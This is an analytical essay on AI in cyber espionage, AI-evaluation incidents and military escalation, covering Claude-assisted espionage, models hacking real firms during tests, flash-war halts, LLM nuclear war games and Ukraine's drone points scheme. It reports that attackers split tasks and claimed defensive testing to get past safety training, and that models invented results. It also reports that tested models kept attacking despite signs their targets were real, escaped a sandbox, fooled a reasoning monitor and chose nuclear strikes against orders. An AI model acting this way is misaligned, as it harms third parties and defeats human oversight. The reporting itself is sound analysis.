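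Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made a few decisions at set points: whether to break into a network after looking at it, whether to use the passwords Claude had collected, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before and after an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude sorted through a database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

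This looks a lot like Drexler's division of labor, in which machines make fast tactical decisions and people make slower strategic ones. The spies still made the important choices themselves, though they had strong reasons to be ruthless and no regulator to satisfy. The setup also resembles his picture of AI services, because the group's software split each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

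I would be wary of resting much on it, though.

 

The operators had a practical reason to check Claude's work, since it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public. That reason weakens as models become more accurate. Spies can also usually wait. This group wasn't going to lose its targets to a rival because an operator took ten minutes to read a report, so we can't learn from this case which decisions people would keep for themselves under real time pressure. Ten minutes is also a short time to judge several hours of work, especially when the system that did the work also wrote the report.

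Splitting up the work also helped the attackers get past Claude's safety training, because each task looked harmless by itself and the operators said they were testing a client's defences. Drexler, who expected small, separate tasks to make AI easier to check, didn't emphasise this effect.

Outsiders have been unable to verify much of this. The security blogger mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had released no technical data that would let others investigate, and asked why Chinese spies would use a closely watched American service when they had Chinese models. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere.

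Attackers have since handed more of their work to AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google described an attacker whose AI agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems. But Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack operation in the wild.

### Tests that reached real companies

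In 2026 several AI developers found that their models had attacked real targets during tests. Unlike in the espionage case, nobody had intended the attacks. Most of these cases involved Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks and measures how well models can break into them.

Anthropic reported the first three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access and asked it to find secret information on another machine. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic later found a fourth case. Meta confirmed a similar intrusion in August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (Kerns, *Gemini hacked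 multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

| Model | Real systems it entered | Response to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company, through a malicious package that 15 systems installed | Kept writing that it was in a simulation and continued |
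| Anthropic research model | A company unrelated to the test | Eventually concluded that it was real and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties | Continued after failing to abort the task |
| Meta's Muse Spark | One company | Not public |
| Google's Gemini | Three companies | Stopped each time, according to Google |

In 2016 a program couldn't leave DARPA's contest because DECREE had no system call for doing so. In these tests, the boundary was a false statement in the instructions. Anthropic's instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the trouble to internet controls and says that models believed they were in simulated environments when they acted on the real world.

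Anthropic gave much the same explanation in July, but revised it in September after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them carry on with the task. Its researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the Mythos 5 incident, one at a time and without the earlier context, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers reran the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

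These intrusions were rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006. But they were rare partly because models seldom found the open connection and had a reason to use it. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access for two difficult challenges, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*.

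Even a boundary that the venue enforces can fail. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That environment was closer to DARPA's contest than Irregular's was, but it ran on ordinary software and shared its flaws.

### General ability and a bounded task

These cases show that general ability is useful for bounded tasks in cyber conflict, but not that cyber conflict needs autonomous goal-directed agents. Claude and Gemini are general-purpose models, and they worked for hours without help. But a model can be able to do many things without having broad goals. The spies gave Claude particular targets and approved each major step. The testers gave it one piece of information to find, and Anthropic found no sign that any of its models had pursued a goal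 beyond that. The cases leave open whether anyone gains by giving a general-purpose model a broad goal and letting it choose its own targets.

The tests do show that a bounded task doesn't guarantee a bounded system. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, so it tried to get an email address, then a phone number, then money to pay for the phone number. Nobody had suggested any of those aims. It had a narrow goal and chose its own means, which puts it somewhere between the two kinds of system. A trading program can't do this because an exchange has no message for opening an email account. On the internet, somebody has to build that limit rather than just tell the model about it.

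This also affects whether using a bounded system puts anyone at a disadvantage. An exchange supplies the limits itself, so a firm loses nothing by accepting them. But when an army or company has to build and check its own limits, a rival that skips this work can move faster, at least until something goes wrong.

### Keeping score in a cyber conflict

A trading firm knows within minutes whether it made money, but a hacking team may not know for months whether it achieved anything, and its victim may know even less. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google's model entered three companies in May, Google learned of it at the end of July, and the public didn't hear until September because Google had decided that the incidents didn't require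 disclosure.

Hidden access makes even a simple count of intrusions misleading. Suppose a government suffers 50 intrusions one year and detects 20% of them, then suffers 30 the next year and detects half. Its official count rises from 10 to 15, although its networks have become safer. If it rewards its security staff or trains its defensive systems based on detected intrusions, it will treat the second year as worse than the first.

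The value of an intrusion also depends on what happens later. Anthropic saw signs that the 2025 group passed its access to other teams for longer operations. That access might produce years of intelligence, or nothing if the victim replaced its servers the next week, but a score assigned at the time of the break-in would be the same in both cases. Claude also invented some results, so an attacker that counts the successes its agent reports would include some that never happened.

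Cyber attackers are also hard to identify. A stock exchange knows which member sent each order, but a company that finds an intruder may have only a rented server's address and some familiar tools, which another group could have copied. A state therefore can't easily tell whether its defences have discouraged a particular rival or the rival has become better at hiding. The same secrecy makes cyber attacks hard to deter.

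Defenders can count the flaws they find, but that count may be a poor measure of their success. People record tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities every year, and attackers exploit only a small share of them. Most of those discoveries therefore probably prevent no attack, though nobody knows in advance which ones will matter.

Flaws can also remain after they are found. By Zhang and colleagues' count, teams in the AI Cyber Challenge patched only about half of the real flaws they found, although a patch earned more points than a discovery. Even after a software maker publishes a fix, users still have to install it, and attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw on machines that haven't been updated.

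### Attackers, defenders and the lessons from trading

The lesson that bounded systems can compete under human-set strategy holds up fairly well for attackers. Break-ins share some of the features that make trading suitable for machines. The goal is clear, attackers usually lose little when an attempt fails, and the agent can often tell whether it got in. But the evidence comes mostly from easy targets. The espionage group succeeded against only a handful of its 30 or so targets, and Irregular says that the company its customers' models attacked lacked several common security practices. None of these cases set a bounded system against an autonomous agent of similar ability, and the trading record has no such contest either.

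Defence suits machines less well. A defender has to keep thousands of different programs working while repairing them, and the AI Cyber Challenge showed how easily one unfamiliar program can stop a system that no person can restart. Defenders can and should employ people to deal with such failures.

Speed also constrains defenders more than attackers, who can choose when to start and can pause while someone thinks. This is something like a trading firm's freedom to leave the market. VentureBeat describes a self-spreading worm that published 84 malicious versions of software packages in six minutes in May 2026. A hospital facing something that fast might need a program to disconnect its network automatically, which would stop the attacker but also cut doctors off from patient records. Its managers can set the rule for disconnecting in advance, as Drexler would advise, but an attacker who learns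 the rule could trigger it deliberately to shut down the network. So attackers can more easily leave tactics to machines and keep strategy in human hands than defenders can.

Joint failure needs a different explanation here, because networks share software and suppliers rather than a price that every program reacts to. One mistake in one of Irregular's tests led several developers' models to attack the same company. The Mythos 5 incident is closer to the Flash Crash, because automated systems doing their normal jobs combined to cause harm. The security company's scanner routinely installed new packages to check them for malware, and installing this one gave away the company's credentials. Mythos 5 then treated the installations as part of the exercise. This was a chain of events rather than a loop like the one in 2010, so it supports the broad lesson better than it supports specific predictions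 about runaway feedback.

Halts imposed by an outside party are the part of the market analogy that transfers worst. The repository that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. An AI company has more control, because every request to its hosted models passes through its own computers, much as every order passes through an exchange's matching engine. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and it banned the espionage group's accounts as it identified them over about ten days. Neither step could retrieve stolen data or stop an attacker who switched to another company's model or to one running on the attacker's own machines.

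If a halt depends on software that judges what an agent is doing, the agent may also mislead that software. A new monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

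Governments could at least provide a referee for the tests. An August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Such rules seem feasible because the developers are identifiable companies that US authorities can inspect and fine. The authorities cannot inspect or fine a foreign intelligence service, which would have to agree to any halt and could secretly keep its access while everyone else stopped.

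## Flash war and the proposal for military circuit breakers

An army has more to gain than a spy agency from ignoring an agreed halt, because it might win a war rather than just keep its access to a few networks. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, saw this difficulty early. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) used the 2010 crash to warn of what could happen when rival military systems meet at machine speed, and pointed out that armies couldn't borrow the circuit breakers that regulators use in markets.

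### Scharre's warning

Scharre compared weapons that choose and attack targets on their own with weapons that wait for a person to approve each attack. Both make mistakes, but they differ in how much damage a faulty weapon can do before somebody stops it. That damage depends on how hazardous the weapon's task is, how fast it works, and how long people need to notice the fault and step in. A weapon that waits for approval may hit one wrong target, while one that doesn't could keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. If an army owns hundreds of these autonomous weapons with the same flaw, they could all fail together.

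Scharre's main military example was the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It first mistook a Tornado jet for a missile, and the crew trusted it. The army then kept its batteries on standby. About ten days later, an operator brought a battery to readiness in response to a false missile track, apparently without realising that it would then fire automatically, and it hit a US Navy F/A-18. These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the war, but with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 allied flights, even a tiny chance of error per encounter was enough to produce such accidents. People failed to prevent either mistake, but they could stop the batteries afterwards, and Scharre thought that a Patriot nobody could stop might have shot down many more aircraft.

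Scharre compared war to trading because armies, like trading firms, build their systems to compete against opponents. The people who run an airliner, by contrast, all want it to land safely. An opponent hides how its systems will behave, pressures the other side to act faster, and looks for predictable habits to exploit. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, rival firms' programs interacted in ways their owners hadn't foreseen, and the people nominally supervising them could do little in time. Regulators can halt trading on a stock market, but in war, Scharre wrote, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", so armed forces would have to build their own fail-safes.

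*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) traced the term for this feared result, "flash war", to a 2017 publication by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Scharre used the term in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He still makes the argument, but in an October 2025 interview he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that he expected the shift to machine-speed warfare to take decades. He found the idea of a speed limit on war appealing but didn't know how anyone could impose one.

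### Forty-five minutes in the South China Sea

Price and his co-authors, three American officers, wrote a fictional scenario to show how a flash war might begin. In it, the United States and China each have an AI system that analyses intelligence and recommends actions. Neither system may authorise lethal force, but the Chinese one can start preparations by itself, such as moving supplies and readying cyber forces.

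At 4:35 one morning, a Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel, which sinks with secret weapons equipment aboard. Twelve minutes later, the American system reports increased activity in Chinese logistics, satellites and power supplies. Officials in Hawaii and Washington begin to confer, and the Chinese system reports the increase in their communications. At 5:15, American leaders take their system's advice and order a show of force. The Chinese system interprets this as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first, and at 5:20 Chinese leaders agree. The American system then recommends a limited nuclear strike, and by 6:24 millions of people are dead.

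The feedback resembles a run of stop orders, because each side treats the other's precautions as evidence of a threat. But traders all see the same price, while each government in the story sees only its own system's interpretation of what the other is doing. The story also challenges the view that human approval is enough, since people approved every attack in it within minutes, using information and options that a machine had prepared. Drexler's leader, making "a quick, gut choice" from a menu, would be in the same position.

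The scenario is fiction, written so that each step leads to the next. A real president might have telephoned Beijing or waited an hour. Most military action is also far slower than trading, since an invasion force takes weeks to assemble and days to move. A flash war is most plausible with weapons that are ready to use at once, such as missiles, air defences and cyber attacks, and much less plausible for a whole land war.

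### A trading halt for weapons

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an army officer, a mathematician and a former bond trader propose that governments agree on an "escalation metric", based on measures such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Arms treaties would then require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker tied to this metric. If fighting escalated too fast, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides. Surveillance would continue, so commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do.

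The proposal relies on a treaty and built-in software because combat has no central control like an exchange, which can halt trading without its traders' cooperation. It's hard to see how the treaty and software could fill that gap. The army that owns a weapon also controls the breaker inside it. It can alter the software after the inspectors leave, and has a strong reason to do so if war looks likely. Checking the breaker properly would also mean letting foreigners read some of the army's most secret code.

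The three writers cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. Its inspectors can count shells and watch people destroy them, and they took about 26 years to confirm that the declared stockpiles were gone. Confirming this was an achievement, but it has little in common with stopping a battle within seconds.

The metric is also a problem because share prices are public, while armies hide their numbers and dispute each other's claims. Suppose each army's breaker trips at 24 attacks in an hour, three times the recent average of eight. If army A's sensors count 30 attacks and army B's count 18, A's weapons stop and B's continue. Even if both breakers tripped together, they would stop only the AI systems. Ordinary artillery and infantry could continue, so the pause would favour whichever army relied less on automation.

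A circuit breaker could also favor one side. The proposal concedes that an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying below the threshold, and suggests designing the metric to catch subtler aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. It also accepts that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats to avoid a wider war, a trade-off few governments facing an invasion would agree to. An aggressor could deliberately trigger the breaker just after seizing a bridge. Unlike a short trading halt, the pause would then preserve the aggressor's gain, because its tanks would remain on the far side of the river. The surveillance exemption covers systems that find targets, so the side with better sensors would end the pause with a longer list of targets.

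Nor can anyone reverse the damage. The exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash, and nobody can cancel a missile strike.

So the proposal does badly on all five conditions for a working halt. It might still help in one kind of case, such as when two navies patrol disputed waters with uncrewed boats. A collision would put no lives at risk, and both navies may fear a wider clash more than they value a local advantage. Each could program its boats to withdraw five kilometres after any contact, and each could see whether the other's boats had done so. Such an agreement could survive without a referee because neither navy would gain much by breaking it.

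### Limits that one side can impose alone

An army doesn't need a treaty to restrict its own weapons. It can limit how far they travel, how long they operate and how many shots they fire, or require a person's approval before they attack a crewed ship. Putting the Patriots on standby in 2003 was a limit of this kind. The nearest market equivalents are a broker's checks on orders and a firm's own loss limits.

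These limits are more useful against a flash war than the market comparison suggests. On 6 May 2010, one firm stopping its sales would have made little difference because so many others were trading. A confrontation between two states has only two main participants, so either can break the loop by not reacting. If American leaders in the fictional war had refused to raise their alert level at 5:15, the Chinese system would have had nothing new to report.

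Restraint works only if the other side is reacting and not attacking, and leaders may have minutes to tell which. It also slows a military's response. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how America would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided badly but faster. The answer probably differs between attack and defence. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles, because a crew that stopped to deliberate would lose the ship. A commander can place few restrictions on those modes and still strictly limit anything that fires across a border. The distinction between attack and defence isn't perfectly clean, since the Patriot, a defensive weapon, killed allied airmen, but it is a much better basis for limits than whether a system uses AI.

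### Hotlines, incident agreements and the UN talks

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the system's satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Moscow and Washington had set up a direct line after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but Scharre doubts that it would have helped, because the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one.

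That seems right for a call made while missiles might be in the air. A hotline is more useful once a mistake is visible, because the caller can then do something an attacker wouldn't, such as pulling ships back or handing over flight data. Giving up an advantage in this way makes the caller's explanation believable.

Agreements about incidents try to prevent the first clash. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships that met at sea. Crews had to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and refrain from simulated attacks, and the two navies met every year to go over complaints. No outside body enforced the rules, but each navy could see what the other's ships did, and neither wanted a war over a collision. Similar rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft look like the most achievable of the measures here, although they would not stop a fight that had already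 started.

Rules that bind everyone are further off. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover such weapons (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

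*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how, on the last night of talks, a plan to negotiate a binding protocol became a plan for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Government experts will now draft a text in 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether to make it binding, which any of them can veto.

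The conference's Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, but the Red Cross regretted it. Even the protocol that the majority wanted would not have provided for a military halt, because it would have restricted weapons without giving anybody the power to stop a battle. Some supporters now want to negotiate outside the convention, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997. That would probably be faster, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and an agreement on halts would be of little use without them.

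### How secrecy removes a deal

Often one side wants a war, or at least prefers it to the terms available, whereas the discussion so far assumes that neither side does. International relations scholars explain such choices with the bargaining model of war, which *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) applies to military AI.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 regardless of who wins. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will accept any share above 0.5 and B any share above 0.3, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The width of that range, 0.2, equals their combined losses from fighting.

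Now suppose A secretly develops software for coordinating drones that raises A's chance of winning to 0.8. Fighting is worth 0.7 to A, so A will accept no less. B still believes A's chance is 0.6 and will give up to 0.7. They can therefore agree only on exactly 0.7.

Suppose the software also lowers the true cost of war to 0.05 for each side, and both sides know this. A wants at least 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. B will give at most 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65. No split satisfies both, so they fight. Yet if B had known A's real strength, any split giving A between 0.75 and 0.85 would have left both better off than fighting. In general, a deal exists only if the two sides' estimates of A's chances differ by no more than the total cost of the war. Secrecy increases the difference, and cheap automated forces can reduce the cost.

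A could tell B about the software, but B would have reason to doubt it, because a weaker A would say the same thing to get a better deal. Proving the claim might destroy the advantage, because if A demonstrates how its drones get past B's air defences, B can repair those defences. Lindsay points out that many plans for military AI depend on speed, stealth and surprise, which a state can't reveal as a threat without weakening them. Scharre made a similar point to Rodriguez. Governments can count each other's tanks, but they have no good way to compare two swarming algorithms without fighting.

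B may risk war even if it hasn't been fooled. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that A has the software, and it can make one final offer. An offer of 0.75 satisfies A either way and leaves B with 0.25. An offer of 0.55 satisfies A only if A lacks the software. B then keeps 0.45 half the time and gets 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 from a war the other half, for an average of 0.30. The lower offer is better for B on average, but it carries a 50% risk of war.

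AI could also make war less likely. If both sides know that one has become stronger, the weaker side should concede more, which can avert war. Better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder, as when American intelligence exposed Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine. Automated war may not be cheap either. Lindsay notes that drones in Ukraine have contributed to a war of attrition. He concludes that AI's overall effect on war is indeterminate, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

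Trading firms don't face this problem, because a firm with a secret and better program doesn't need to persuade a rival to give up a share of anything. If two traders disagree about what a stock is worth, they trade, and one of them turns out to be wrong. The loser normally loses no more than the money in its account. Lindsay more broadly contrasts commerce, which has contracts and courts, with states, which have neither to protect them from one another. Secret algorithms are ordinary on an exchange, but between hostile states they can rule out a peace that both would have preferred.

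The model also implies limits to what a military halt could achieve. A pause helps if the shooting started by accident, because the deal that kept the peace is still available. If the war began because no deal was acceptable to both sides, a pause mostly gives them time to rearm, unless the first hours of fighting have shown B what A's software can do. In that case, B might use the pause to offer the 0.75 it refused before.

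### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders may one day have only minutes to act on a machine's advice, so it matters what the machine tends to recommend. In 2024, Rivera and co-authors ran one of the first large experiments on this, using language models that are now long out of date. The models governed invented countries and could take actions ranging from negotiating trade agreements to launching nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all of them escalated at first. Peaceful actions remained more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. The same article describes 2025 tests of 12 newer models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

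In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play whole crises against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options, without numbers. Each side also announced an intention, which it was free to ignore. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

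| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached threat of strategic strikes or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but that figure includes any game with a move at or above a certain rung of the escalation ladder. The ladder places threats of strategic strikes above tactical use, so some of those games may have involved only threats. The samples are also small. Each model played 14 sides, so Gemini's 7% is a single game. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation had exaggerated a slightly less extreme choice.

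Twelve games had a deadline, after which the losing side could not recover. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore it. It still sent nuclear signals, such as alerts and posturing, but rarely crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold every time and won most of its games. Payne admits that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Threats also worked badly, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one in any game.

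The accidents are relevant to flash war because a side that escalated by mistake knew it had done so, while its opponent saw only the act. Some models then decided to exploit the error, reasoning that the other side would now think them reckless. A hotline would have been of limited use against such an opponent.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on single questions, with no opponent and no later turns. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. The models answered each version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, they could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% (ERNIE 4.5, from China's Baidu) to 23% (GLM-4.7, also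 Chinese). Nearly all of those answers recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

The two studies agree better than their figures of under 2% and 95% suggest. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time in Payne's games without a deadline and 100% of the time in those with one. The 100% rate is the one that needs explaining, and its likely cause is a scenario that made losing certain unless the model did something drastic.

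### How far to trust the war games

Payne's scenarios are, as he says, deliberately artificial. The states are invented, the game has a winner, and a model that loses faces no consequences. Language models are trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy and fiction, and may be producing the kind of story that fits such a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. This supports the sceptics, since behaviour in a game may not carry over to a real crisis. It is also slightly alarming, because an officer planning an exercise or a contingency would describe the problem in much the same way.

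The answers also depend heavily on details that shouldn't matter. That study changed only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In their own study, all five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate at which one model chose nuclear options by eight percentage points. Models chose those options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

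This instability makes it risky to call a particular model hawkish, but it doesn't make the models look any safer as advisers. A commander who asks once gets only one from a range of possible answers and can't see the others.

The biggest gap is that none of these experiments had a human commander. Payne's models acted directly, and Jensen and colleagues counted recommendations. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A president could ignore bad advice, as Petrov ignored a bad warning, or trust it, as the Patriot crew did. Lamparth and co-authors found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, which suggests that human judgement might correct for some of the models' aggression, but they tested the two separately. The most important experiment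 would give real officers a confidently worded recommendation from a model and a few minutes to decide, then measure how often they overruled it. Jensen and colleagues list this kind of study as future work.

### Speed, joint failure and halts between armies

Lesson 2 was that when decisions must be made quickly, machines take over tactics and people keep control of strategy. Machines already handle tactics in missile defence, and competition will probably extend this to other areas. But people need time to decide strategy, and an army under attack may not have it. Human control of strategy seems most secure before a war and during a long one, when leaders can reject advice and ask for alternatives, and least secure in the first hour of a crisis. Governments can unilaterally create more time for decisions, for instance by preventing AI systems from starting military preparations that a rival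 would notice.

Although the term "flash war" is popular, there is little evidence from war for lesson 3, that systems which each work as designed can fail together. No one has recorded a flash war. The Patriot shootdowns and Petrov's false alarm were failures of one side's system and involved no feedback loop between two sides. The remaining evidence is a short story and some simulations. The mechanism does appear to be present, since rival forces watch and react to each other. The lesson is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about fast weapons, but it is a poor guide to war in general.

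Lesson 4 applies differently depending on who imposes the limit. Limits that an army puts on its own weapons can contain a malfunction and sometimes break a feedback loop. A halt that binds both sides needs an authority above them, which great powers lack but smaller states sometimes have. If a country depends on a larger one for ammunition, satellite images or software updates, that supplier can force it to stop fighting. A supplier that also has influence over the enemy can act as something like a referee. But this pressure takes days to apply, which is fast enough to end a conventional war early but too slow to stop one that lasts two hours.

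## Ukraine's points scheme for drone strikes

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that AI succeeds in business because companies can give it good data and clear judgement about goals, and that war tends to destroy both. If they are right, lesson 1, that bounded systems can compete when humans set their strategy, should mostly not hold in combat, because nobody could give such a system a task it could learn to do well.

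Ukraine has tried to create some of the missing conditions during a war. Its drone units earn points for strikes they can prove on video, and they spend the points on more equipment. The scheme is probably the hardest case for Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, because it gives one part of combat something close to a measurable payoff.

### Why AI suits business better than war

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easy, where prediction means filling in any missing information, such as whether it will rain or whether a grey shape in a photograph is a tank. It can't determine whether someone should carry an umbrella, because that also depends on how much they mind getting wet. As prediction gets easier, data and judgement become more valuable. A ride-hailing company can automate its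 routes and bills because it has standard maps, records of past trips and a settled idea of what it wants from a trip.

Companies get these things from institutions, including technical standards, contracts and courts. In war, enemies hide and deceive, and people on the same side disagree about aims, targets and acceptable losses. Lindsay also draws on the bargaining model, in which the outbreak of war is a sign that somebody has misjudged the balance of power.

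In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning. Lindsay applies all eight to war. These five show the contrast with trading most clearly:

| Condition | Trading | War |
|---|---|---|
| Many past examples with known results | Firms have years of prices and orders | Wars are rare and differ from one another; exercises provide some tactical data |
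| Clear goals and feedback | Profit, often within minutes | Goals are vague, disputed and liable to change |
| A stable pattern to learn | Rules change slowly, though profitable patterns fade | Both sides keep changing weapons and tactics |
| Tolerance for error | One bad trade usually costs little | High for a missed shot, very low for a hostage rescue or nuclear operation |
| No need to explain each decision | A firm can often profit from a pattern it doesn't understand | Commanders demand reasons, and a court martial may too |

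Trading is less stable than this suggests. When a firm finds a profitable pattern, rivals copy it and their trades gradually eliminate it, so firms have to keep retraining their models. But a rival can't change what counts as an order or stop the exchange from recording one. War is fairly tolerant of error, and Lindsay accepts this.

He also sees uses for military AI, and expects it to work best where an army's own procedures have made a task predictable, as in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. He allows that AI might excel at tactical combat if someone could model the fighting as a game won by destroying more of the enemy's forces while preserving one's own. But he questions how much of war fits that description, and Ukraine has been trying to make more of it fit.

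### From a video to a drone

Ukraine began the scheme, officially called Army of Drones: Bonus, as a trial in August 2024. Shevko (2025) reports in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* that a unit must submit two videos of each attack. The first comes from the attacking drone, usually a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which carries explosives and sends its operator live video until it hits something. The second, usually from a surveillance drone, shows the result. The unit uploads both to Delta, the army's digital system for tracking the battlefield. Analysts in Kyiv then check each claim and give different scores for hitting a target and destroying it, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

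Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, a government website where they choose equipment from manufacturers and the defence ministry pays for it. Mukhina (2026) reported for the news site Euromaidan Press that by November 2026 the site had about 1,800 items and units had ordered more than $2 billion worth of equipment. Items in stock arrived in about eight days. These deliveries add to what the state sends through its ordinary supply system.

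Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reports that Ukraine's National Guard had collected more than 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million, or about $115 a point. A unit earns 12 points for killing or badly wounding a Russian infantryman, enough to buy nearly $1,400 of equipment.

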